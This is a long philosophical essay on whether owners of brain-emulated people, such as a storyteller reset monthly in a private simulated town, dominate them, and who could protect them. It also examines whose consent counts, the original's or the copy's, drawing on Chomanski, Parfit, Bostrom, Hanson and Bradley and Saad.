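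One could object that vulnerability is often good for us. People in love can hurt each other badly, and nobody thinks they should avoid love for that reason. Chomanski answers that adults choose to become vulnerable to their friends and lovers, and can generally survive without them. Airline passengers trust other people with their lives, but they chose to fly. Nobody can ask an emulated person beforehand whether they accept such dependence. He finds small children a closer comparison, but children grow out of their dependence, whereas an emulated adult could remain as helpless as an infant for life.

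Vrousalis, unlike Pettit, does not think that power over someone is enough for domination, since parents and lovers have such power too. On his account, someone dominates by taking advantage of that power disrespectfully. He judges whether conduct is disrespectful by asking whether the people involved could discuss the reasons for it openly without anyone having cause for shame or guilt. The owner could say over dinner, "I invited you because you tell good stories." It would be much harder to say, "I erase your memory every month because you become tiresome once you know me." So Vrousalis could condemn the resets without condemning everyone who has power over someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) lists whether having power can be enough, or whether someone must exercise or abuse it, among the main disputes about domination.

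### The genie's offer

Chomanski explores the dispute by imagining a device hidden in a person's body. Whoever holds the remote control can change the person's mood, intelligence or personality, or kill them instantly. The device never fails and nobody can destroy it. In his story, a genie offers a man called Balthasar one of many frozen embryos that would otherwise probably never develop. By magic, the embryo will become a child with a good chance of a decent life, but the child will carry the device and Balthasar alone will control it. If he refuses, the child will never live.

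Chomanski considers this offer in three worlds. In a perfectly just world, where everyone does what justice requires, he thinks the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept it. There is no risk that Balthasar will abuse his power, so nobody needs to vet or watch him. In a cruel world, where people are selfish and often enjoy causing pain, it would be wrong to make the offer or accept it. Inspectors would not help, because they would be as cruel as everyone else.

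Most people in our world are neither saints nor sadists. Balthasar probably wouldn't go out of his way to hurt the child, but he might neglect her when her interests conflicted with his, or fail to understand what she needed. Chomanski says it is far less clear whether the offer is permissible in this case. He concludes that the answer depends, at least in large part, on what others can be expected to do with their power over the vulnerable person. Good institutions can make it more acceptable to create such a person by giving selfish people a reason to behave as just people would.

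Chomanski also distinguishes Balthasar's decision about whether to accept the power from the genie's decision about whether to allow a system in which somebody like Balthasar can have it. The same distinction applies to the town. A conscientious person might reasonably trust themselves with thirty scans, but a society that lets anyone buy a machine and an archive also trusts the worst buyers.

A republican, someone who shares Pettit's view of freedom, will disagree with Chomanski about the just world. Even when the child is thirty, her character and life will still depend on what Balthasar wants. He will never use the switch, but only because he doesn't want to, so by Pettit's definition he dominates her. Chomanski could reply that it is hard to name anything she loses. She will live exactly as she would have without the device, and if she knows what Balthasar is like, she has no reason to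 be afraid.

This reply is strong, but the example does not settle whether justice requires Balthasar to give up his power. Chomanski stipulates that Balthasar does whatever justice requires, so if it is unjust to keep an adult in your power, he would lock the remote control away where nobody could reach it. The two views differ more clearly over an owner who has treated residents well for twenty years. On Chomanski's view, this record counts heavily in the owner's favour. A republican would say that it shows only that the residents have a kindly master, and that the owner should still accept some outside check. Both would worry about a stranger taking over the machine if the owner died or went bankrupt.

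### The obligations of a god

In a 2015 article, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creating someone increases our obligations to them. They imagine a case very like the town, a computer game full of conscious characters. The person running it can adjust the characters' minds, send disasters, raise the dead and return the whole world to a saved point. If the characters have a word for "god", it might literally refer to this person. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that such a person would also have a god's obligations, probably including a duty to make sure nobody in the game suffers needlessly.

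They compare this with two more familiar relationships. An employer's duties are usually too weak a model, though they might be enough if the artificial being can survive independently and takes the job willingly. A parent's duties fit better when the creator supports a being and shapes it as it grows, but an emulated adult has mature judgement from the start and needs no upbringing. The comparison with a god seems closest for emulated people, because someone else controls their whole environment.

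An owner might say that the residents owe their lives to the machine and have no right to demand anything more from it. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with the story of Ana and Vijay, whose son has had eight happy years. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather have a boat than go on paying for him, and since nobody else can easily take him in, they kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had expected to pay until he was eighteen, but that obviously does not excuse them. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that if the child owes a debt for his existence, his parents cannot call it in. They also hold that lowering the moral status of a being with a human psychology because the law calls it property is about as odious as doing this to human slaves was.

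Schwitzgebel and Garza's view puts strong demands on the owner but does not by itself require the owner to give up control, so even a good owner could keep a god's power over the emulated people. They do say that creators must support the beings they make or at least send them into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. Parents eventually send their children into the world, and a republican would say that the owner has not done the same for the emulated people.

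### Caplan and Hanson on slavery

If Chomanski is right that permissibility depends on what people can be expected to do, it matters whether they would enslave emulated people. The economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson debated this in 2016, after Hanson published *The Age of Em*. They used his word "ems" for emulated people.

Caplan expects a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argues that most people would not regard them as human, so the law would not protect them. At first, humans would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and self-interest would lead them to pick docile people. He also thinks copying would remove the main selfish reason for treating workers well, which is that employers do not know how much each worker can do. An owner could start a few dozen copies of someone, make their lives depend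 on how well they worked, and see how much they achieved. The owner could then threaten every later copy with terrible pain for doing less.

In Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan adds that sympathy is one of the main things preventing slavery today, and that people would treat ems worse than other mammals and more like video game characters. He doubts that ems would be conscious, and if they aren't, he thinks the arrangement would be a great success for humans. If ems were enslaved as he predicts but were conscious, the result would be a moral catastrophe.

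Hanson had already set out his side in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that reviews the economics of slavery. Some owners kept full control and used the threat of pain, as with galley rowers and cotton pickers. Others let slaves decide the details of their work, seldom hurt them and let them keep some of what they earned. This arrangement was more common for domestic slaves and for jobs that needed creativity, attention or a pleasant manner. Hanson expects most ems to have complex jobs of this sort, in which full control would be inefficient, and he thinks slavery would add little to what employers could get from free workers in debt.

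Hanson also denies that docile people make the best workers. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says the most productive people he knows are nothing like the robotic servants Caplan has in mind, and asks Caplan to name any who are. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he reports that Caplan considered the work of Soviet nuclear scientists a powerful example of what people can achieve under coercion. Hanson also points out there that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless someone kills the first people against their will, they will be volunteers who expect decent treatment.

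In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey argues that slaveholders would have trouble supervising ems. An ordinary em worker might run so fast that a human who checked on it once a day would be checking only once every three or four years of the em's time. He compares the worker to a sailor on one of the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, and says slavery rarely worked well at such a distance. He also doubts that an owner could know what such a worker was capable of, since the work would keep changing.

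Hansen (2016), a different economist, challenged Hanson's history in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, saying that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. Even so, Hanson has given better reasons than Caplan for doubting that terror would be the most efficient way to run complex work. Caplan is more convincing about what might happen without legal protection. Hanson concedes a good deal on this point in his Overcoming Bias post, where he says that attitudes to slavery could change and that, if the law allowed it, copies of a single enslaved em could fill an entire slave sector.

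Neither economist is mainly concerned with someone who keeps emulated people for pleasure. The owner of a private town can run it inefficiently without losing out to competitors. The storyteller's situation resembles the milder kind of slavery Hanson describes, in which the master treats a slave well because a frightened companion is poor company. The comfortable house and polite conversation are therefore weak evidence that the storyteller is free. Hanson thinks full control is the main reason to dislike slavery, and that milder arrangements are not strongly objectionable if people choose them freely. But he also says that a worker is more like a slave the harder it is to change jobs, and the storyteller cannot change jobs at all.

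### Protections, and who would pay for them

It is not hard to list rights for emulated people. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* proposes several, including a right not to be shut down against one's will, a right to privacy, and a right to see one's own source code and not have others alter it. Following a talk by Sandberg, it adds a right to run in real time, so that emulated people can deal properly with everyone else. These rights would cover most of what the owner can do, but someone has to enforce them for people who cannot leave the machine or contact a lawyer.

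Chomanski warns that the enforcers will be imperfect too. Officials could neglect emulated people or use them for their own ends, just as owners could. Republican thinkers have long shared this concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Roman tradition had separate words for domination by private people and domination by the state. The usual republican answer is to let citizens contest what officials do. Chomanski does not dismiss this answer, but he doubts that voters who know little about politics would find out how well the government was protecting emulated people.

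As a safeguard, the state could vet and license buyers before they run anybody, much as the philosopher Hugh LaFollette once proposed to license parents. Chomanski repeats an objection from Christopher Freiman, that politics often shapes the rules about parenting more than evidence does. If running emulated people brought money or prestige, people who stood to gain would try to control the licensing office. Licensing could be used in the private town, since it does not require the residents to earn anything. However, it would mainly keep out obviously unfit buyers. The polite owner would probably get a license and would then have as much power as before.

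Review boards, which approve research on human subjects, seem less suitable. John Basl argues that without oversight, researchers on artificial consciousness are less likely to consider their subjects' welfare. Chomanski replies that there is little solid evidence that review boards protect human subjects, partly because nobody has a workable way to measure how well they do it. The owner of a private town also isn't doing research, so would have no reason to go to a board.

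Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to inspect any computer that could house digital minds, including private ones. To protect the owner's privacy, they suggest that a digital inspector could have full access to the machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Anyone could check how the inspector worked by reading its source code. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. If the inspector were itself conscious, its memory loss would also awkwardly resemble the storyteller's monthly resets.

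Inspection could protect people who earn nothing, because the state would pay for it. But inspectors can only enforce existing laws, so legislators would first have to decide whether resetting someone is a crime. Chomanski compares inspection with child protection, where several studies found that official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. The comparison gives us reason to doubt that inspection would be enough, though a town that nobody can inspect is surely worse.

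Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, has proposed a more direct remedy, which is to give emulated people strict privacy protection and either legal protection for the hardware they run on or ownership of it, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines could help keep others out. This would remove much of the owner's power instead of relying on the owner to use it well. Chomanski objects that ordinary people would still have to enforce the law. Encryption could also obstruct the inspectors, and a cruel owner could use it to hide a prison. Thirty people who owned their machine but had no income could not pay for its electricity, and whoever paid the bill would gain much of the power the old owner had lost.

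Chomanski prefers competition among protectors. He assumes that emulated people could earn money and would spend some of it on protection. Agencies would compete for their business and have a reason to look for mistreated people, because each one would be a potential client. Alternatively, emulated people could choose their citizenship, and governments would compete to attract them as taxpayers. In either case, emulated people could leave a bad protector for a better one. He admits that some governments might instead define abuse narrowly to attract research, and that he is not sure how to prevent this.

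Competition would make a great difference to a prosperous emulated engineer but not to the residents, who have no money. Their poverty is partly the owner's doing, since the perfumer's work is valuable and the owner takes it without paying her. An agency might defend her in return for a share of the wages she could earn elsewhere. It would have less reason to defend a resident whose only talent was being pleasant company. Chomanski mentions that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could buy protection before their scans. If the copies are new people, the originals could still buy protection for them, as parents set aside money for a child. But an owner would prefer scans from people who hadn't bought any.

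*Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers a person who has moved into a private simulated universe where some of the other inhabitants may be conscious. Ziesche and Yampolskiy would require this person to have an extra sense that picks up measurements of suffering in the inhabitants they deal with. When the signal passes a threshold, the person must stop whatever is causing the suffering, or the software could stop it for them. The policy would also forbid deleting inhabitants who do not want to be deleted, except in self-defence. A biological owner could have a warning light instead of a new sense.

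The policy places no burden on the inhabitants and would be useful against careless cruelty. Ziesche and Yampolskiy admit that it does not cover suffering the person did not cause, such as boredom, or stop a sadist from getting some inhabitants to torment others. A more basic limitation is that the light responds only to suffering. Nobody in the pleasant town is suffering, so the light would stay off through all of the storyteller's resets. The policy would also need a way to stop the owner, who controls the software, from disconnecting the light.

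Another of Chomanski's ideas may suit the residents better. He would let other people sue on behalf of a mistreated emulation and keep part of the damages. He proposes this for emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts or pay for protection. The residents can speak for themselves, but they have no money either, and in these lawsuits the money would come from the owner. The danger is that people would profit from abuse and so hope to find it. Chomanski suggests that companies insuring the creators against such claims might help limit this danger.

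So somebody else has to pay for people without income. The law could make owners fund run-time in advance, and an independent company could hold the money and the hardware. If each resident also had a way to contact the outside world that the owner could not block, and a right to move to another host, they would no longer depend on one supplier who could refuse them at will. The company would also have power over them, but courts could supervise it, and the residents could leave. Under this arrangement, the owner could still invite the storyteller to dinner but could not reset him without his agreement.

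None of this would help people in a machine that nobody knew about. Chomanski thinks secrecy would be difficult because the work needs many staff and large resources, and he suggests that agencies might detect hidden laboratories by their energy use. That is plausible for a laboratory making the first emulations, but less so for someone who has obtained finished scans and only needs to run them, especially if the hardware becomes cheap and small enough to keep in a spare room.

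## Whose consent counts: the original's or the copy's

Suppose the owner hides nothing and has a signed consent form. The man whose brain was scanned to create the storyteller signed it a year before he died. It allowed a laboratory to scan him, an archive to sell the scan, and any buyer to run him for company. The owner thinks this answers every complaint, because the storyteller is getting what he agreed to.

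An ordinary employee agrees to her job more than once. She signs a contract, turns up on the first morning, and comes back the next day when she could have stayed at home. An emulated person could also agree at three stages: as the original before the scan, as the copy on waking, and as the copy for as long as the arrangement lasts. But philosophers dispute whether the copy is the same person as the original who signed, while nobody doubts that the same employee agrees each time. The copy's owner can also make the copy forget a refusal, which an employer cannot do to an employee.

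### Who signed the form

The original can consent to the scan, since it is his brain and people already leave their bodies to medical schools. Whether he can also consent to the life the copy will lead depends on whether the copy is the same person. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. Respondents thought emulation would probably arrive before other ways of reviving people preserved by present methods, but they were divided on whether it would be genuine revival. The group was small, but some respondents' doubt is notable because McKenzie and colleagues expect practitioners to be more optimistic about the field than other scientists are.

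Two donors could therefore sign the same form and mean different things by it. One expects to wake up in the town, while the other thinks he is leaving a record of himself that somebody will use to make a different person. At least one of them misunderstands what he is agreeing to, and consent based on a serious misunderstanding is weak even if nobody has lied.

In *Personal identity*, Derek Parfit (1971) denied that the question worrying both donors, "would it still be me?", must have a definite answer and great importance. In his best-known example, surgeons transplant the two halves of his brain into two different bodies, and two people wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, he would have survived in that body. But he cannot be both people, because one person cannot be identical with two (Parfit, 1993). Parfit argues that his relation to each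 of them still contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, so what matters cannot be identity. In his view, what matters is the continuity of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker.

On this view, the fifty perfumers cannot each be the woman who went to the laboratory, but each may have everything she would have wanted from surviving. Whether her signed consent counts as theirs is then also a matter of degree. On the first morning it is about as much theirs as a promise made the day before is still the promiser's, and it becomes less theirs as they change.

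Michael Cerullo, one of the organisers of the biostasis survey, thinks that a person can continue as two people. He starts from an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Cerullo believes this leaves two separate streams of consciousness, although others dispute it. People who lose one half of the brain carry on as themselves, so either half could have carried on alone, and he sees no reason why its survival should depend on what happens to the other. He concludes that both streams continue the original one, and that if a scan left the original alive, she and her emulation would both be the person who existed before the scan. Carboncopies, a foundation he works with, defends this view, which he calls branching identity, against the common objection that the original's consciousness stays in her head while a new one begins in the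 computer. Critics say the theory explains these cases no better than Parfit's does. If Cerullo is right, each of the fifty perfumers signed the form, and any of them can say that she has changed her mind.

Others hold that a copy is a new person who remembers somebody else's life. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that people could survive as software only if a mind were abstract, like the text of a novel, which can exist in many printed copies. The leading theories of identity treat a mind as one particular concrete thing. If they are right, the storyteller's original died, and somebody else woke up. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* defends branching by distinguishing a type from its tokens, as when one word appears many times on a page. But even if the perfumers are tokens of one type, each of them has to consent for herself. If forty-nine are content and the fiftieth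 wants to stop, the others' contentment does not answer her objection.

### If the copy is someone new

One adult cannot usually consent for another. Guardians may decide for people who cannot decide for themselves, but they must act in those people's interests, and the storyteller can decide for himself once he is awake. So if he is a new person, his original's signature only gives the owner permission to use the scan, which the dead man might otherwise have objected to. Feygin and colleagues left open whether a contract with the original binds an emulation who had no part in signing it. On this view it does not, because someone else made the promise.

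The owner might reply that the storyteller would have signed too. On his first morning he has the same values as the man who did sign, so this prediction is safer than most we make about other people. But predicting that someone would agree is not the same as asking him. If you lend your brother your car every weekend, he can be almost certain that you will say yes again, but you may still object if he takes it without asking.

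The prediction is also less reliable than it looks, because the original signed while thinking of the copy as somebody else. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 18*, a guide to part of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) written for an online reading group, points out that people who do not identify with their copies would agree to copying with almost no assurances about what happens to the copies, and that one could probably find many such people today. An archive that relied on signatures would fill up with their scans. Each copy would wake up remembering having reasoned that none of this would happen to him. He would share his original's values but have opposite interests, and might regret the signature as soon as he understood where he was.

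### If the copy is the man who signed

If the storyteller is the same person as the original, he gave consent himself, but he gave it in the past. A patient who has signed a consent form can still refuse just before surgery, and a volunteer can leave a medical trial halfway through. The storyteller's earlier consent shows that he was willing at the time, but it does not permit anyone to continue after he tells them to stop.

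It sometimes seems right to hold people to an earlier decision. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit a great estate and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will grow less generous, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and tells her to think of his ideals as essential to who he is. When he does ask in middle age, she may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

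An owner could likewise claim to be keeping faith with the original. But the nobleman's wife gains nothing by refusing her husband, whereas the owner gains a companion. The nobleman also bound himself only to part with some land, and he remains free to live as he likes without it. Some psychiatric patients sign directives telling their doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. This is justified because the illness impairs their judgement and the treatment is for their own good. A storyteller who is tired of telling stories isn't ill, and the owner's reason for wanting him to continue isn't the storyteller's own good.

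Now suppose the man signed nothing, and the owner bought a stolen scan of him. If the copy is the same person as the original, he lay down in a clinic and woke up in a stranger's town with no way home, which is very much like abduction. Bostrom and Shulman write that, with digital minds, software piracy can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They also think that moving someone from one computer to another can preserve what he cares about in survival and, if he consents, need not be objectionable. So whether a transfer is a kidnapping could depend on whether he agreed to it.

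If the copy is a new person, the thief has wronged the original, much as someone who steals medical records wrongs the patient, but has not taken the copy away from anywhere. The copy still remembers a home, a job and the people he had dinner with the night before, and he will miss them as a kidnapped man would. An owner who is unsure which theory of identity is true therefore cannot treat the theft as harmless to the copy.

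### Selling one's own copies

If people may sell their own labour, perhaps they may also sell the labour of their copies. Bostrom considers an economy of emulated workers in the eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence* and doubts that it matters much whether they are slaves or free employees. If competition has pushed wages down to the cost of staying alive, a free worker spends everything he earns on necessities, and a slave's owner pays for the same necessities. If regulations raised wages, investors would look for and copy "voluntary slaves", Bostrom's term for workers willing to accept less or even to hand the surplus back to their employers.

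In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, one reader replies that earning a low wage is not like being a slave, since most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves. Another thinks it fanciful that investors would search for people eager to give their wages away, since they would only need people willing to be copied for low pay. The first reply seems right. Bostrom's comparison shows that a slave and a low-paid free worker would have the same amount of money, but the free worker can leave an employer who mistreats him for another who pays equally badly. If he has signed that freedom away, his position is closer to a slave's, so the question is whether anyone can sign it away.

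John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a contract to become a slave should have no force. He thought society should let adults run their own lives, partly because a person's choice is evidence that he wants what he chooses. But a man who sells himself, he argued, gives up every later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that anyone be "free not to be free". Robert Nozick disagreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he wrote that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. He said little in support of this, but it follows naturally from his view that people own themselves, since people can normally sell what they own. We also let people make choices they can't reverse, such as being sterilised or giving away a kidney.

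Mill's defenders can answer that someone who gives away a kidney still runs the rest of his life, and that what a person wants may change over the next thirty years in ways he can't foresee. Nozick's defenders can reply that marriage and military service carry the same risk. The dispute is hard to settle when a person will bear the consequences of his own contract, but much easier for copies if they are new people, because Nozick's argument allows a man to sell only himself. Someone who sells a new person's labour is in the position of Kavka's couple, who conceive a child for a slave trader.

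Branching identity gives the seller a better case. Suppose the scan leaves the original unharmed, so that one continuation of him goes home with the money and the other wakes up in service. He can say that he knew both would be him and accepted the bad life along with the good one. But once he has branched, the two have separate bodies, money and views of the arrangement. People sometimes accept a hard year for the sake of an easy one afterwards because they will be there to enjoy it, but the serving copy never gets the easy life.

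The conflict is plainer on the philosopher David Lewis's account of division, which Parfit disputed. Lewis held that two people existed all along and shared their early life, as two roads may share a stretch before they fork. If he is right, two people signed the contract with the same hand, and neither could know which of them would be paid. A defender could call that a fair lottery, but a solicitor acting for both would have to point out that one client was about to lose everything he had. Mill would add that even the loser of a fair lottery should be able to leave.

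One reader of *Superintelligence 18* proposes that the law should treat everyone copied from one individual as a single unit, with one vote and joint responsibility for crimes. The unit could govern itself however it liked, even as a dictatorship. The reader suggests this might be fair because the copies made their choices before they split, and a copy whose fellows enslave him must be the sort of person who would have enslaved them. Another reader asks what happens if somebody arranges in advance that one copy will be abused and another will benefit. The arrangement is worthless if the abused copy can appeal to the law, but if he can't, the law treats torture as the unit's internal affair. Surely he must be able to appeal, because a copy who would have abused another has not thereby agreed to be abused himself.

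Some obligations could still pass to every copy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of a digital mind might share rights and responsibilities, for example in intellectual property or reputation, since we already hold people responsible for what they did years ago. Fifty perfumers could share the royalties on a formula that their original invented, or repay her debts from a common fund. But they could not share a duty to live in somebody's house as his companion, because one particular copy would have to live that life.

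### Asking the person who wakes

The owner could avoid most of these problems by asking the emulated storyteller for his consent. Whether or not he is the same person as the man who signed, he is the one who will live in the town. Bostrom and Shulman propose, very tentatively, that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. An emulated adult clearly can, so on their principle the owner must ask him, even if the original's paperwork is in order.

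The owner, however, can ask the storyteller for consent only once he is already running. He can consent to what happens next, but he can't retroactively make it permissible to have started him, just as a grown child can't give permission for his own conception. The owner therefore still needs one of the earlier arguments about creating people to justify starting him.

The answer also depends on what happens if the storyteller refuses. If the owner will delete him, he is choosing between telling stories and dying. Whether this is a generous offer, as the owner may claim, or a threat depends on what the owner already owes him. A stranger who says "I'll feed you if you sing" is offering a job, but a father who says it to his small son is threatening to starve him. An owner who has created a man with no other source of run-time is much more like the father. One reader of *Superintelligence 18*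 expects that, in a low-wage economy, people facing starvation would agree to extensive experiments on their own minds in return for little more than a guarantee that they wouldn't be left in terrible pain. Their consent would be sincere, but it would tell us little because every alternative would be worse.

For the question to be fair, the storyteller therefore needs a tolerable way to refuse. He might stay in the town as a neighbour with no duties, or move to another host. It would also help if someone other than the owner asked him, since he might not want to disappoint the person who controls his run-time.

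### How to obtain a yes

Bostrom and Shulman also propose that informed consent does not reliably protect even minds as capable as human adults, particularly when somebody has engineered that consent. An owner can engineer the storyteller's consent even if he can't edit the storyteller's mind.

The owner can begin by choosing which scan to use. If the archive holds forty good storytellers, the owner can wake each of them, describe the arrangement and keep the one who likes it. This seems no worse than a series of job interviews, provided the owner does not delete the other thirty-nine for disliking the arrangement and isn't simply looking for the most compliant person.

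The owner can also choose the moment at which the man starts. Bostrom describes emulated workers whose owners store them in a carefully prepared state. The worker remembers finishing top of his class after years of training, then a holiday and a good night's sleep, then a rousing speech and some stirring music. He is eager to begin and not much troubled that he will die at the end of the working day. In the storyteller's case, the owner could save his state on an evening when the whole town had applauded him, and put the question to him in that state every time. People generally accept decisions made in a good mood as valid, but they can also reconsider them the next day. A man who is always restarted from the same evening has only a short time to reconsider before the next restart.

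"Lena", a short story by qntm, is about a scan of this kind. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) describes it as science fiction in the tone of a Wikipedia article, which follows the first brain scan from its popularity in 2031 to its overuse and eventual obsolescence. In the story, Miguel Acevedo volunteers to be scanned, and his copies wake up excited that it worked. The fictional article praises his cooperativeness as if it were a technical specification. Users get the most work out of a copy by giving him a false date from the early years of the research, when he would still expect to be among colleagues. Acevedo comes to regret the scan and wants every copy deleted, but by then the copies are everywhere.

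The owner can also hide the fact that the town is a simulation. The storyteller then thinks he is a guest in a pleasant country place, and when he says he would love to stay on, he is agreeing to something that isn't on offer. A fact matters to someone's consent if knowing it might change his answer. The storyteller would surely want to know that one person can stop the whole town, that nobody can leave, and that he has told the same story to the same listener forty times. An owner might argue that the storyteller's ignorance does no harm, because if Chalmers is right that life in a virtual world can be about as valuable as ordinary life, the storyteller may care little what the town is made of. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify hiding the other facts.

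Doctors used to hide cancer diagnoses to avoid frightening patients. They have largely stopped, because most patients want to know, and because a patient who doesn't know he is dying can't decide how to spend the time he has left. Some owners would give the same reason for hiding the truth from the storyteller. The truth might horrify him for a week, but he might then decide that he likes the town anyway, and his informed agreement would count for much more.

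Finally, the owner can reset the copy each time he refuses and ask again. Suppose the owner tells him everything except about any earlier attempts, and he would accept only one time in ten, depending on his mood and how the owner puts the question. Started from the same state and given the same words, the software might repeat his answer, so the owner changes the wording a little each time. The chance that he has accepted at least once is slightly better than even after seven attempts and 88 per cent after twenty. If the owner uses recorded messages and runs the copy at twenty times normal speed, twenty half-hour conversations take half an hour of clock time. When the copy accepts, he remembers being asked only once.

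The man in that last conversation never had the power to prevent what followed, because the owner would have gone on until he accepted. Asking for consent is meant to give him that power. Taken alone, the conversation could still be a model of good practice, since he understands the terms, nobody threatens him and he gives his own reasons. His position differs from that of a woman who accepts a suitor's tenth proposal, because she remembers turning the suitor down nine times, can draw her own conclusions about him, and can tell him to stop asking.

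### Emma

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) tells the story of Emma, an emulation made by a company called OpenMind, and lists ten ways in which the company seems to wrong her. OpenMind combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers and starts Emma from the averages. She isn't a continuation of any of them, so even on Cerullo's view nobody who signed a form is Emma, and she has no original whose consent could count for her.

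One of the ten wrongs is deception. OpenMind repeatedly makes Emma believe she has escaped into the real world, to see what she will do there, and her apparent relationships are illusions. Bradley and Saad say that we can object to this without sharing Kant's view that lying is always wrong. Someone who gains by lying about his military service does wrong even if nobody suffers much, and OpenMind deceives Emma about nearly everything, mostly for other people's benefit.

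Another is brainwashing. When Emma begins to think that it would be wrong for humans to dominate artificial minds, OpenMind deletes the belief. It adjusts her until she deeply holds the values it wants her to have and they feel like her own. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on them. Memory erasure, though not listed separately, makes much of the rest possible. When Emma makes a choice OpenMind dislikes, it erases her memory, alters her and tries again. It also regularly erases her memory when she has behaved as intended, to keep her from forming plans. For office work, it starts her off believing that she has just had a nap and is back from a nice holiday, much like Bostrom's eager workers.

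Bradley and Saad think it is unlikely that OpenMind could put this right by getting Emma to agree. The process that produces her consent has to begin before she can give it, so she cannot have consented to that process. She also cannot give informed consent while OpenMind is deceiving her about her situation. They add that we should demand stronger evidence of consent when a treatment would normally harm the person receiving it and is not for their benefit, as hospitals do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger. And because OpenMind keeps drastically altering Emma's mind, her agreement at one stage does not show that she agrees at the next.

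Paying Emma would not help much either. Bradley and Saad consider a case in which OpenMind puts the market rate for her work into a bank account. Emma could not easily reach the money, and she has had no real chance to look for another job. They compare her to prisoners and slaves, who may be better off with some pay than with none but can still be exploited.

Bradley and Saad do not present Emma as a typical case, and the storyteller's position is better in one important way. Nobody manufactured the values he uses to judge the owner's proposal, which weakens the objection about the process that shapes consent. The objection about deception still applies in full if the owner conceals the resets. OpenMind can at least argue that an emulation with bad intentions might be dangerous, whereas the town's owner would be deceiving a harmless man to make the evenings more enjoyable.

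### Agreement that can end

Even if the storyteller sincerely consents on his first morning, that consent doesn't cover ten years of work. An employee who signed willingly in January may resign in June, and courts in many countries will make her pay damages for breaking her contract but won't order her to keep working. Mill discusses Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. He agrees that people should be able to release each other from such engagements, but thinks that anyone who encourages another person to rely on him takes on obligations to that person. The storyteller might owe the owner some notice before leaving, but not the full ten years of work.

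In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers emulated people kept under very strict supervision. He writes that, at a minimum, the system could rely on volunteers who can withdraw whenever they like. Those who withdraw could be stored, with a commitment to restart them later in much better conditions. The proposal shows that a right to withdraw is technically simple. However, it protects these people only if the owner keeps the promise to restart them, and they cannot object while in storage if the owner forgets.

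The monthly reset is a greater obstacle to the storyteller's continued consent than the lack of an exit. To keep agreeing to an arrangement, people have to be able to compare what they were promised with what they got. An employee who notices that her wages are late for the fourth time can decide that she has had enough, but the storyteller can't notice a pattern like this because each reset erases his memory of the month. If something about the owner begins to bother him after three weeks, the same thing will happen every month for ten years without his knowing that it has happened before.

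The resets keep the storyteller close to the person who consented, but only by preventing him from changing his mind. An owner who had read Parfit might claim that this keeps his consent fresh. If the links between a person and his earlier self weaken as he changes, an ordinary man gradually becomes less like the person who signed, whereas the storyteller is never more than a month from the saved state and remains almost exactly the person who agreed. But closeness the owner has enforced is not evidence that the storyteller still consents, just as a wife's constancy would not be evidence of a happy marriage if her husband had drugged her to keep her as she was on their wedding day.

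It would help if the storyteller could write in a diary that the resets did not erase and that someone other than the owner kept. On each first morning he would read that this was, say, his fortieth month, what he had enjoyed, what had annoyed him, and whether he had wanted to go on. Like people with severe amnesia, he would have to rely on his own testimony instead of memory, but he could object to a pattern and not just to a bad evening. The owner would probably hate the diary, because it would let the storyteller know him as well as an old friend does, which the resets were meant to prevent.

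Perhaps the storyteller would read it all and still agree. He might love first meetings and be bored by old friends. On the first morning of the month he has nothing yet to lose by a reset at the end of it, so the owner should ask him on the last evening, when he has a month of conversations, a half-finished story and perhaps a new friend across the street.

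## How copies and running speed count

The storyteller is one man living at normal speed, so an owner who wants to treat him well at least knows how many people to ask and how long a month is for him. Both are harder to settle for the perfumer, because fifty copies of her are running at twenty times normal speed. Suppose the work gives each copy a headache that she experiences as lasting two hours. The town may then contain a hundred hours of headache, or only two if fifty identical headaches count as one. Someone could also argue that the headaches barely matter, because they last six minutes by the owner's clock.

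### Two brains in the same state

If the fifty copies start from the same saved state in identical laboratories, smell the same samples in the same order, and run on perfectly reliable hardware, they will go through exactly the same states all day. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He leaves aside whether the copies are the same person, since one person might have two matching experiences, or two people might share one.

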